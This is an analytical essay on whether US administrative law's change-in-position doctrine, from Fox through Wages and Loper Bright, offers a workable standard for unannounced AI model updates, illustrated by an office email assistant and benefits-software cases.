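# Limits of the agency-reversal analogy for AI model updates

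## How courts review an agency's change of position, and how AI updates resemble it

The change-in-position doctrine, a rule of United States administrative law, lets a government agency change its policy if it shows that it knows it is changing course, gives reasons, and considers the people who had seriously relied on the old policy. The name comes from the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), but the requirements developed over the previous four decades.

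An update to an AI model can create a similar problem. When a provider changes the model, an instruction that the user hasn't changed can produce different behaviour, much as an agency can change its reading of a rule without rewriting it. This resemblance suggests using the legal test for agency reversals as a standard for model updates, but whether the test suits that purpose depends on details that a one-sentence summary leaves out.

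### What agencies do, and what courts can do about it

An agency is a public body that Congress has given a task by statute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new tobacco products may go on sale, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and enforces a ban on indecent language. Congress usually sets such tasks in general words. For example, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the agency has to decide whether a particular product, such as a vaping liquid called Killer Kustard Blueberry, meets that standard. An agency interprets the statute's words through regulations, rulings on individual cases and less formal guidance, which together make up its reading of the statute. That reading changes when the agency starts to treat the same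 words as requiring something else.

People harmed by an agency's change of position can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". That phrase covers complaints that the agency got the law wrong and complaints that it decided badly, whatever the right answer may have been. To judge the second kind, courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave an explanation that connects the facts to its choice, not whether they would have chosen the same policy.

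If the explanation fails, the court can vacate (cancel) the decision and remand the matter (send it back to the agency). Under a principle that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges may uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so they cannot supply a better explanation. The agency may return with the same policy and sounder reasons, so courts mostly make an agency reconsider in public and only occasionally stop it.

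### How the test took shape

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed federal regulators' decision to rescind a requirement that cars have passive restraints, such as airbags. The Court held that an agency rescinding a regulation must give a reasoned analysis, and a fuller one than if it had never acted. Some lower courts took this to mean that every change of position needs better reasons than an initial decision would.

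The Supreme Court rejected that view in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). For years the FCC had treated swear words used for emphasis, rather than literally, as indecent only when a speaker used them deliberately and repeatedly. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once during the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC ruled that a single use could be enough and declared its earlier contrary rulings "no longer good law". It did not penalise NBC, because the old precedents would have permitted the broadcast. Two years later it applied the new reading to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie on Fox programmes, again without a penalty. The statutory ban on "indecent" language did not change during this period.

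Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion upheld the Commission and set out what an agency must do when it changes a policy. The agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still on the books. It must have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not persuade a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one, since the conscious change is enough to show that the agency thinks the new policy is better. Scalia called for a fuller justification when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

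An agency failed that test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Federal law exempts from overtime pay any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" who mainly sells or services cars, and the dispute was whether the exemption covers service advisors, the dealership employees who talk customers through repairs. The Department of Labor had proposed a rule that would have exempted them, but its final rule in 2011 did the opposite. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the department did not explain the change. Dealerships had arranged their pay around the exemption for decades. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to a rule issued this way. The Court did not decide whether service advisors were owed overtime, and the case returned to it in 2018.

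In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court extended its review from whether an agency should change a policy to how the agency ends it. The department had abruptly ended DACA, a programme that protected many people who had come to the country as children from deportation, arguing that it had been unlawful from the start. The Court held that even if the department was right, it should have weighed what participants stood to lose and considered more gradual ways to end the programme, such as a phase-out.

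*Wages* brought these rules together under one name. The Court heard argument in December 2024 and decided the case on April 2, 2025, according to its docket, though some commentary gives the year as 2024. The FDA had rejected many applications for flavoured e-cigarette products, and two manufacturers complained that its guidance had led them to expect an easier standard. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, reduced the doctrine to two questions. Did the agency change an existing policy? If so, did it show that it was aware of the change and give good reasons for it, taking into account serious reliance on the old policy?

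Most of the manufacturers' case failed because the Court found that the FDA had not changed its position. The FDA had never promised in its guidance that applicants could do without rigorous evidence. It had made flavoured cartridges its top enforcement priority, but had created no safe harbour for other devices. Alito allowed that companies "may have come away with the impression" of a less demanding standard, but the Court did not treat that impression as a prior agency position.

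Alito added that the FDA would have won even if its treatment of different devices had changed. Survey data showed young people moving from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables, which gave the agency good reason to worry more about flavour than about the type of device. The manufacturers also had not shown serious reliance, because a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not count. He contrasted that belief with the decades of industry practice in *Encino*.

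The manufacturers did better with their argument about marketing plans, which described how they would keep their products away from minors. The FDA had called these plans critical but then did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency". By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the agency no longer disputed that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because it had since read nearly identical plans from other companies and refused those too. The Court sent that question back to the appeals court without resolving it.

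Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to positions that an agency first took formally. Both sides in *Wages* assumed that it also covers nonbinding guidance, and in a footnote the Court assumed the same "without deciding" the question. A provider's published description of how its model should behave looks much more like guidance than like a regulation, so the analogy depends on a question the Court has left open.

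### Changes of policy and changes of legal reading

An agency may change its policy within the limits of a statute, or it may change its interpretation of the statute itself. The law on the second kind of change shifted sharply in 2024. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to uphold an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005) applied this rule to changes of interpretation. An agency could replace one reasonable interpretation with another, even if a court had already adopted a different one, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this deference. Judges now decide for themselves which interpretation is best, although a statute may still give an agency discretion.

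The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, addressed the consequence for changed readings in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* in February 2026. Immigrant groups had challenged an agreement under which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would give taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. They argued, among other things, that the IRS had changed its view of whether the law allowed this without explaining why. The judges found that the statute plainly permitted the sharing and that the groups had identified no final decision open to review. Judge Harry Edwards added that when a court has concluded that a statute unambiguously supports an agency's new reading, the agency has nothing left to explain, and sending the case back for better reasons would be "a useless formality".

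Reed Shaw argues in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the holding is narrower than it sounds. Shaw works for Governing for Impact, which has written about the doctrine as something litigants can use, so he has a stake in its survival, but his distinctions are sound. The decision does not affect policy choices or statutes that delegate a judgement, as when Congress tells an agency to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" standards for workplace safety. It also leaves in place the duties to account for reliance and to deal with earlier factual findings, so far as the agency has discretion in those matters.

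Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer get a remand on a question that has a single right answer. Another post on Notice & Comment describes a dispute over whether a trucking facility counted as a "mine" under federal safety law. Before *Loper Bright*, the D.C. Circuit sent the government's interpretation back for a better explanation. Afterwards, the same court decided the question itself, ruling two to one that the facility was a mine.

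This distinction is useful for AI updates. If an instruction has one correct reading and an update brings the model closer to it, the change is a repair, and requiring reasons for it adds little. The doctrine matters when the wording leaves room for judgement and the old and new readings are both defensible.

### A current example: when has construction begun?

A 2026 tax dispute over the phrase "beginning of construction" illustrates the whole test. Certain clean-energy tax credits depend on that phrase. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a developer could show that a project had begun either by starting physical work of a significant nature or by paying or incurring at least 5 percent of the project's total cost. Solar developers had relied on both methods since 2013, according to the National Law Review's *The 5% Safe Harbor May Be Back, But Questions Remain* (2026). In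 2025, the IRS abolished the 5 percent method for wind projects and for all but small solar ones in Notice 2025-42.

Environmental groups, a city and others sued, and on June 6, 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly struck the notice down in *Oregon Environmental Council v. IRS*. *District court vacates IRS notice eliminating 5% safe harbor* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm EY, gives two grounds: the IRS had not provided a reasoned explanation for a significant shift, and it had not adequately addressed taxpayers' reliance on long-standing guidance. The reliance was clear because developers had built contracts and financing around a spending threshold. The court applied the doctrine to a notice, which is much less formal than a regulation, but a single trial court cannot settle the question that *Wages* left open.

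Judge Kollar-Kotelly vacated the notice nationwide, restoring the old test for developers, and sent the matter back to the IRS. But many projects had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, four weeks after the ruling. NAESCO's *Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026), a trade association's advice to its members, warned that the government would probably appeal and that, by the court's own estimate, appeals would almost certainly outlast the deadline. Developers therefore did not know whether they could keep relying on the old test.

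### The analogy, part by part

Suppose an office gives its AI assistant a standing instruction to "forward urgent messages". The old version of the assistant judges urgency by content. When a caretaker writes that water is dripping onto the fuse box in the east stairwell, it forwards the message to the manager, although the message doesn't contain the word "urgent". Then the provider updates the model, while the office changes nothing. The new version looks for the word "urgent", so it forwards an advertisement headed "URGENT: last day for conference discounts" and leaves the caretaker's message in the inbox.

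In the analogy, the instruction corresponds to the statute or rule. "Urgent" is a general term, like "indecent" or "beginning of construction". Whoever wrote the instruction chose the word before the cases arose and could not have listed them all in advance.

The model takes the agency's place as the interpreter to whom somebody has delegated the cases. Its reading of an instruction is what it treats the instruction as requiring across many cases. The comparison is already slightly imperfect here, because the assistant's reading of "urgent" is not written down. The office can only infer it from which messages arrive, whereas the judges in *Wages* could compare the text of the FDA's guidance with that of its refusals. One missed message might be a mistake that the old version would also have made. To answer the doctrine's first question, whether the position has changed at all, the office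 would need a run of similar messages and some record of how the old version handled them.

The update corresponds to the kind of change of position that the legal doctrine still covers after *Centro*, because "forward urgent messages" leaves the assistant to judge what is urgent. A keyword rule is crude, but an office that had missed too many explicitly flagged emails might prefer it. If the instruction had been to forward everything from the alarm company, and the old version had kept missing some of those emails, an update that caught them all would simply be a correction.

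The users are the people who relied on the assistant. Perhaps the manager stopped checking the inbox at weekends once the assistant had proved dependable, and the office let its on-call rota lapse. That is reliance in the ordinary sense, but it falls short of what the Supreme Court has asked for, which in *Encino* meant decades of practice across an industry. A court that applied the *Wages* standard strictly would probably give very little weight to a few months of convenient habit.

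Lawyers and computer scientists already use law to guide how AI systems behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys this field and describes three approaches: building systems that comply with the content of legal rules, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems apply instructions and principles, and using legal structures, such as the duties an agent owes to a principal, as blueprints for trustworthy systems.

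Interpretation is the pathway closest to the "urgent messages" problem. Kolt and colleagues point out that the principles developers write for their models are often ambiguous, and that lawyers have long experience in deciding what ambiguous words require. They also draw on administrative law, noting that in the United States the legality of an agency's decision depends on the reasons the agency gives for it. They suggest that AI systems might have to give legally valid justifications for their decisions.

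The three pathways, however, concern how an AI system should act in the case before it, whereas the change-in-position doctrine concerns the step from one policy to the next. Kolt and colleagues also distinguish legal alignment, which shapes the AI system itself, from legal regulation, which binds the people who build and deploy it. A duty to acknowledge and explain an update could only fall on the provider, so it would come under legal regulation. The pathways therefore provide no rule for updates, and borrowing the doctrine for that purpose needs its own defence.

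### What an update can touch

The word "update" suggests a new model, but providers can alter behaviour in many other ways. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possibilities into three layers:

- **The model layer** is the weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. A provider can alter them by further training, by distillation (training one model to imitate another) or by quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run).
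- **The system layer** is the machinery around the model. It includes the system prompt, which holds the provider's own standing instructions, and the classifiers that filter what goes in and comes out. It also takes in the documents and tools the model can reach, the routing that decides which model handles a request, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into units.
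- **The surface layer** is the product through which people reach the model. A chatbot and a programming interface may behave differently under the same model name, and a provider may swap models in the middle of a session.

The office's problem could have several causes. Further training might have made the model more literal. A new line in the system prompt might tell it to act only on explicit cues. A router might have begun sending short emails to a smaller, cheaper model. The manager can't tell these causes apart, because in each case the manager sees only that a message stayed in the inbox.

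Model names are of limited help in telling whether a model has changed. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, while an alias is a stable name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. An office that connects to an alias may therefore move to a new version without choosing to. Even a snapshot can behave differently over time, because changes in the system layer can alter results while the weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. In the tax case, by contrast, developers who wanted to contest the end of the 5 percent method had a numbered notice to challenge in court.

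### Where the likeness may break

The comparison may fail in four places, most obviously on intention. The FCC knew that it was ending the exemption for isolated swear words, and said so. An engineer who trains a model to write tidier summaries may never have thought about forwarding email. If the shift in how the model applies "urgent" is a side effect of that training, nobody decided anything about urgency, so there may be nothing to examine under a doctrine that requires awareness of the change.

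The analogy is also limited because agencies and AI providers have different mandates. Congress gives an agency its powers, and the agency's leaders may change course because an election has changed the government. According to Federal Tax Procedure's *D.C. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Limiting Test for Clean Energy Credit* (2026), for example, the IRS notice followed a presidential executive order. A provider answers to its customers, its investors and the general law. It may need less justification than an agency because it is a private firm changing its own product, or it may need more because nobody elected it to decide what counts as urgent.

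Courts expect an agency to state its reasons when it acts. An AI provider may have no reason to give for a particular change in a model's behavior, even if it hides nothing. It can explain that it retrained the model to cut costs or reduce errors in some other task, and still be unable to explain why the caretaker's message no longer gets through.

A last doubt about the analogy is that a change to a widely used model can alter how it handles many unrelated instructions at once, for unconnected users whose purposes the provider does not know. Notice 2025-42, by contrast, affected wind and solar developers, who knew which rule they depended on and had lawyers to read it. The scale of a model update may strengthen the case for safeguards, but it also makes it hard for the provider to find out who relied on the old behavior and weigh what they would lose, as *Regents* required the Department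 of Homeland Security to do.

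## What the law assumes about intention and electoral authority

When the FCC ended its tolerance of isolated swear words, it could say what it had thought before, what it thought now and which rulings it was giving up. The Supreme Court's requirement in *Fox* that an agency "display awareness" of a change assumes that the agency has held both an earlier position and a later one and can compare them. When an update makes an assistant stop forwarding the caretaker's message, nobody may ever have held either position.

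### Why awareness matters to the test

Under *Fox*, an agency's burden of justifying a change in policy is light only if the agency consciously chose the change. If an agency changes course by accident, it has made no choice for a judge to defer to.

Under *Fox*, an agency may not depart from a policy *sub silentio*, or silently. A court applying that rule doesn't need to know whether officials hid the change or failed to notice it, because under *Chenery* it looks only at the explanation the agency gave at the time.

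An early version of the rule appears in *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), a dispute over whether banks could charge late fees that their credit-card customers' home states prohibited. *Administrative Change* (Kozel and Pojanowski 2011) quotes Justice Scalia's warning in that case that "sudden and unexplained change" might be unlawful, as might a change that ignored legitimate reliance. But in *Brand X*, the Court treated unexplained inconsistency as, at most, a reason to find a change of interpretation arbitrary. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack 2025) recounts that the Court quoted this line from *Brand X* in *Loper Bright* when it complained that *Chevron* had let agencies change positions as much as they liked.

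The justices in *Fox* disagreed about how much an agency has to be aware of. The FCC had tolerated isolated swear words used for emphasis because it first read *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) as protecting them. In that case, the Supreme Court had let the Commission treat comedian George Carlin's radio routine as indecent. In 2004, the FCC decided that *Pacifica* had left the question of isolated swear words open. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by three colleagues, objected in dissent that the Commission had never acknowledged that its earlier policy had rested on a different understanding of *Pacifica*. The majority was satisfied because the FCC had named the rulings it was abandoning.

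A provider that announces "improved instruction following" would not meet even the majority's standard. It shows that it knows it has changed the model, but it does not identify any earlier treatment of "urgent" that it is giving up.

### Policy choices and claims about meaning

Kozel and Pojanowski argue that courts should also ask what kind of reasoning led to a change. An agency uses prescriptive reasoning when it weighs evidence, applies its expertise and decides what would be best, as the regulators in *State Farm* did when they studied the costs and benefits of automatic seat belts. It uses expository reasoning when it works out what a statute or court decision already requires, as immigration officials did in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) when they defended their asylum standard mainly by pointing to the statute's text and structure.

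New evidence or new leadership can explain why an agency now prefers a different policy. But if it changes its reading of the same legal text, people may suspect that it is presenting a preference as a legal conclusion. Kozel and Pojanowski would therefore let agencies change policy fairly freely, so long as they acknowledge the change and consider reliance on the old policy. They would have judges decide the question afresh, without deference, when an agency changes its interpretation of the law. *Loper Bright* has since required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, whether or not the agency has changed its position.

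The two kinds of reasoning lie on a continuum, as Kozel and Pojanowski accept, and *Fox* shows how an agency can combine them. The FCC needed a new reading of *Pacifica* to make its change, but it also argued that broadcasters could now bleep out a single word more easily and that exempting isolated expletives would encourage swearing.

An AI update combines prescriptive and expository reasoning differently, because the provider makes the policy choice but someone else wrote the text. The provider reasons prescriptively when it decides to retrain a model to lower costs or reduce errors. When the model applies "forward urgent messages", its task is closer to exposition, since the office chose the words and the assistant is supposed to do what they require. A policy choice about costs or errors can therefore change how the model reads someone else's text. To the office, the update resembles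 the kind of change that Kozel and Pojanowski trust least, because the same words now produce a different result for reasons unrelated to the wording or the office's wishes.

The worry about disguised motives transfers less well, because it assumes an agency that gives reasons. A retrained model's new treatment of "urgent" comes with no stated reason, so there is no false reason to expose. The distinction between policy and interpretation is more useful for sorting the explanations a provider might give afterwards. If the provider says it made the assistant more cautious because users had complained of false alarms, it is defending a policy and can fairly ask for some latitude. If it says the new version understands instructions better, it is making a claim about what the office meant, which the office can judge better than the provider can.

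### Colorado's accidental rules

Public agencies ran into unintended rule changes when they began to translate benefits law into software. In Colorado, a statewide computer system helps county workers decide who receives Medicaid, food stamps and other support. Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule caused it to deny Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another caused it to deny Medicaid to pregnant women, in violation of federal law, and a third caused it to end food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law.

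Citron attributes these errors to poor translation. Benefits policy often depends on several conditions at once, while programmers prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but it made six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In Citron's view, programmers who do this make rules without intending to.

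She also allows for a less innocent source. Front-line officials develop their own working habits where policy is unclear, and software can make such a habit permanent. Some of the 900 rules may therefore have begun as somebody's choice. Still, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that wrong rules entered benefits systems "more often by mistake or inattention".

The errors came to light bit by bit. Citron drew on the maintainers' release notes, which recorded their corrections, and on a report by the consultancy Deloitte that found 175 defects in the Medicaid rules in 2005. A state audit in 2006 described how the telephone line that the system's website recommended for emergencies gave callers nine options, none of which helped with food stamps or Medicaid. People who had lost benefits could not easily find the faults themselves, because the system kept no record of the facts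 and rules behind each decision.

The remedy Citron documents was to correct the rules one at a time. The maintainers fixed the rule about pregnant women in February 2005 and the one about cancer patients in March 2007. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado also repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps, a category that includes more than miscoded rules.

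Elsewhere, people went to court over similar faults. New York's benefits software gave applicants for food stamps a menu of immigration statuses that left out "battered qualifying alien", so people with that status couldn't apply. In *M.K.B. v. Eggleston* (2006), a federal judge ordered New York City agencies to make the system comply with established policy. In Florida, the online application had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, and staff couldn't override it. The state settled a legal challenge by agreeing to add the option. On Citron's account, both disputes were about the gap between the software and the existing rules, so the programmers' intentions didn't matter.

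### Arkansas's deliberate change

Arkansas, by contrast, replaced its method on purpose. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home each disabled person on Medicaid should receive. In 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to allocate hours to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018).

Seven recipients sued over the change in January 2017. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), their lawyers accused the department of hiding the algorithm from public input and oversight. The plaintiffs alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's November 2017 decision. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing their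 hours. It agreed that they faced irreparable harm and would probably win, and it didn't require them to exhaust the department's own appeals first. The 43 percent figure remained an allegation about the plaintiffs' own care, not a finding about all 8,000 recipients.

In May 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public notice required by the state's Administrative Procedure Act, and barred it from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. The department issued an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt the following week, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The Arkansas Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of the judge's order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

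By the time the Supreme Court of Arkansas ruled on the state's appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had adopted another rule by the correct procedure and the judge had lifted his injunction. The justices therefore found nothing left to decide. The recipients had gained a delay and a chance to comment, but no lasting right to the old method.

The department in *Ledgerwood* lost under a state law about public notice, so this is not a change-in-position case. Still, the courts applied ordinary rulemaking law to a new way of allotting care even though software carried it out. The case also illustrates the difference between intending to use a method and intending its effects. The department chose the algorithm, but officials can choose a method without considering what it will do to each person's hours. Similarly, an AI provider that retrains a model intends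 the training without necessarily intending any particular change in how the model reads an instruction.

### Can an agency plead accident?

An agency would gain little by arguing that it never meant to change a rule. Suppose a federal agency had run Colorado's system and said that the limits on cancer patients were a mistake. It would have either changed its policy without acknowledging the change, if the limits counted as policy, or disregarded rules still on the books, if they didn't. *Fox* forbids both. An accidental change is therefore harder to defend under this doctrine than a deliberate one, because the agency can't say that it prefers the new rule.

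The usual remedy is for a court to send a decision back for better reasons. This assumes that someone made the decision deliberately, so it suits accidents less well. Nobody could have given good reasons for denying Medicaid to pregnant women, who needed a corrected rule and the benefits they had lost. When a change is unintended, restoring the old rule does more good than asking for an explanation.

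This argument needs a written rule, however, and AI users often don't have one. In Colorado, a reviewer could compare the code with the statute and see that the code was wrong. No statute establishes whether a message about water on a fuse box is urgent. The old assistant's tendency to forward such messages may have been as unplanned as the new assistant's tendency to ignore them. A provider could then defend itself as the FDA did in *Wages*, by arguing that users had formed an impression of how its product worked and that it had never adopted that behaviour as a position.

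The difficulty is greater when nobody writes the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Auditors can still check that system against eligibility law, which exists independently of it. A system told to "forward urgent messages" would have to be checked against what the office meant, which the office may never have written down.

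The doctrine's assumption about intention therefore causes difficulty mostly with the old behaviour. If the provider never adopted that behaviour, a user can show that the model has changed but not that the provider has abandoned a position. A provider could remove the difficulty by publishing how its model should treat a class of instructions, or committing to a set of worked examples. An accidental departure would then breach a standard the provider had set, much as Colorado's code breached the law.

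### What an election allows

Agencies can justify some changes by pointing to an election, which no AI provider can do. Regulators began to undo the 1977 passive-restraint rule in *State Farm* in 1981, after a new president had taken office. Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed with the Court only in part, wrote that the change seemed related to the election. He considered a "change in administration brought about by the people casting their votes" a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its programmes. Three other justices joined his opinion.

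In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court used a similar idea to justify deferring to agencies. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency had read that phrase to cover a single piece of equipment, such as a smokestack. Under a new administration, the agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could avoid the permit process by offsetting new emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court upheld the new reading, reasoning that agencies know their subject better than judges do and answer to a president who has a constituency, while judges have none. The argument from accountability still holds after *Loper Bright* where Congress has left a real policy choice to an agency.

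But an election has never excused an agency from giving reasons. The government lost *State Farm*, and Rehnquist confined his point to agencies that stay within the bounds of rational decision-making. In *Fox*, Breyer warned against letting agencies change major policies because of "nothing more than political considerations or even personal whim". The majority required less explanation than Breyer would have, but it still required good reasons.

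A dispute over union finances shows how the two requirements apply together. In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the Department of Labor decided that certain intermediate union bodies had to file financial reports even if all their member unions represented public employees. Bressman and Stack report that the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could read the statute this way, but found that it had not given a reasoned analysis for the change. The department supplied the analysis, and a lower court upheld the policy in 2008. Two years later, under President Barack Obama, the department returned to its earlier view. Each administration could choose its own policy, but the Bush administration still had to explain its choice even though it had won an election.

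Some scholars think that courts already ask too much of elected governments. Damon-Feng (2024) argues in *Administrative Reliance* that confusion about reliance lets partisan litigants effectively veto changes in federal policy and shifts policymaking power from the executive to the courts. She would limit reliance claims to people with concrete expectations based on a right, status or benefit that an agency had granted them. Her proposal would exclude most users of an AI model, who have received no such grant. The democratic part of her objection doesn't help an AI provider, however, because a court that questioned a model update would not be overriding a choice made by voters.

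### How often agencies reverse themselves

The Court in *Loper Bright* described a legal system in which agencies changed their interpretations at will and left people in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". To test that description, Bressman and Stack searched D.C. Circuit decisions from January 2004 to January 2024 for cases in which the court had found a statute ambiguous and upheld an agency's interpretation as reasonable. They included only regulations issued after public notice and comment. For each regulation, they checked whether the agency later reversed the interpretation that the D.C. Circuit had approved.

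They found 96 such decisions and three reversals. The first was the rule on union finances. The second was on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular sites. The FCC had classed broadband as an "information service" in 2018 and reclassified it as a "telecommunications service" in 2024. The third was on a rule that tied federal student aid to whether a course prepared students for "gainful employment", which the Department of Education rescinded in 2019 and a later administration brought back in 2023. All three followed a change of party in the White House, so elections do lead agencies to reverse interpretations, but agencies seldom did so for rules that a court had upheld.

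The result depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. Bressman and Stack require the new interpretation to be wholly inconsistent with the old one. The wildlife service removed federal protection from grey wolves in some states, then across most of the country, and later restored it in most states after a court order. None of this counts, because the service never gave up its view that it could remove protection from part of a species. A change that upset many people's plans without reversing an interpretation wouldn't count either. Agencies often amend their rules. An earlier study that Bressman and Stack describe traced 462 revisions to about 180 original rules, though two-thirds of those revisions used procedures meant for small or uncontroversial changes.

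The sample also covers only one court and leaves out guidance and individual rulings, where the FCC made its change in *Fox*. Agencies have had less time to reverse the rules the court approved most recently. And without a comparison group of rules that no court had reviewed, the study can't show that judicial approval caused the stability. The low number is still good evidence against the idea that agencies routinely reversed interpretations once a court had told them they could.

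Procedure may have helped to keep the number low. Bressman and Stack cite an argument that slow rulemaking lets an agency make credible commitments, because companies know a major rule is hard to change and can invest in reliance on it. An AI provider can retrain a model or edit a system prompt without notice and comment. Its users can't count on change being difficult unless the provider makes it so by contract, for instance by promising to keep a snapshot available until a certain date.

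### Where a developer's authority comes from

An AI provider can point to other sources of authority. It owns or licenses the model, and its customers accept terms of service, which may reserve a right to change the product. Customers can leave if they dislike a change. Some developers have also asked members of the public to help write the principles that guide their models.

At their strongest, these sources support the argument that providers need less permission than agencies. The FDA can keep a product off the market nationwide, and a manufacturer can't move to a competing regulator, which is a good reason to make the agency explain itself. The office that uses an email assistant can cancel it, buy another or go back to reading the inbox. It consents to a single product and needn't wait years to reconsider, whereas a voter has to choose a whole government at once. A provider whose updates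 annoy its customers also risks losing them to competitors, without a judge having to decide what "urgent" ought to mean. If the office wanted protection from change, it could have paid for a fixed version or negotiated a better contract. And a duty to justify every shift in behaviour might discourage providers from fixing real defects.

This is a persuasive defence of a provider's right to update its product, but it depends on customers being able to see the change. The office can't leave because of a new reading of "urgent" if it doesn't know about it. It may discover the problem only when the stairwell floods, and then it may blame the caretaker. Silent updates therefore weaken the freedom to leave, which is supposed to make public oversight unnecessary. Similarly, a contract clause that permits changes shows that the customer accepted updates in general, but the customer may have had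 no idea that this one would affect emergency messages.

Switching providers may also fail to restore what the customer has lost. A rival's assistant will interpret "urgent" in its own way, and if the provider has withdrawn the old version, nobody sells the behaviour that the office depended on. Some of the people affected never had a choice of provider. The caretaker, for example, signed no contract and can't switch, yet whether anybody comes to help may depend on how the assistant interprets his message.

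Public input could answer part of this objection, because it reaches people who are not customers. Companies mostly write the policies that their models follow, and Kolt and colleagues say that important choices about those policies are often opaque and lack sufficient public input or scrutiny. They contrast this with law, which in a democracy ideally comes from open and accountable procedures. Among the promising responses, they cite projects that drew safety principles from participants in public deliberation and others that collected preferences from demographically diverse groups, but they say it remains to be seen how far developers will adopt these methods.

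Even a well-run exercise of this kind would give a provider a limited mandate. Participants might agree on general principles, such as that an assistant should be helpful and should protect people from harm, but both versions of the office's assistant could be described as following them. The provider's training would still determine what the principles meant in practice. A stronger mandate would require the provider to consult participants again about the specific cases that an update treats differently. Participants would also need some assurance that their answer could affect the release, since the exercise is only advisory if the provider is free to ignore the result.

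The private sources of authority therefore let a provider choose a new policy for its own product, and may excuse it from proving to a court that the policy is wise. The provider must still tell customers what it has changed, because their consent and freedom to leave count for little without that information. An elected government must acknowledge its changes even when voters have given it a mandate to make them, and a provider that relies on its customers' choices has at least as much reason to do so.

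## Repeated tests of deployed models

A customer can look for an unannounced update by asking the model the same questions on different dates. Researchers have done this since 2023, with uneven methods. Their results are relevant to the first question under the legal doctrine, which is whether a position has changed at all.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then powered ChatGPT, on eight tasks: two kinds of maths problem, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require combining several facts, programming, a medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. The study is now mostly of historical interest because these models are several generations old.

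In one maths task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. In the other, the models counted "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of the squares of its digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. GPT-4 did improve on the questions that combined several facts.

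The detailed results suggest that GPT-4 had not lost its ability to recognise primes. The June version called nearly every number composite. A model that always gives that answer scores zero on a list of primes, 50 percent on a list that is half primes and 100 percent on a list of composites. The June score therefore reflects the model's default answer and the mix of numbers in the test more than its arithmetic.

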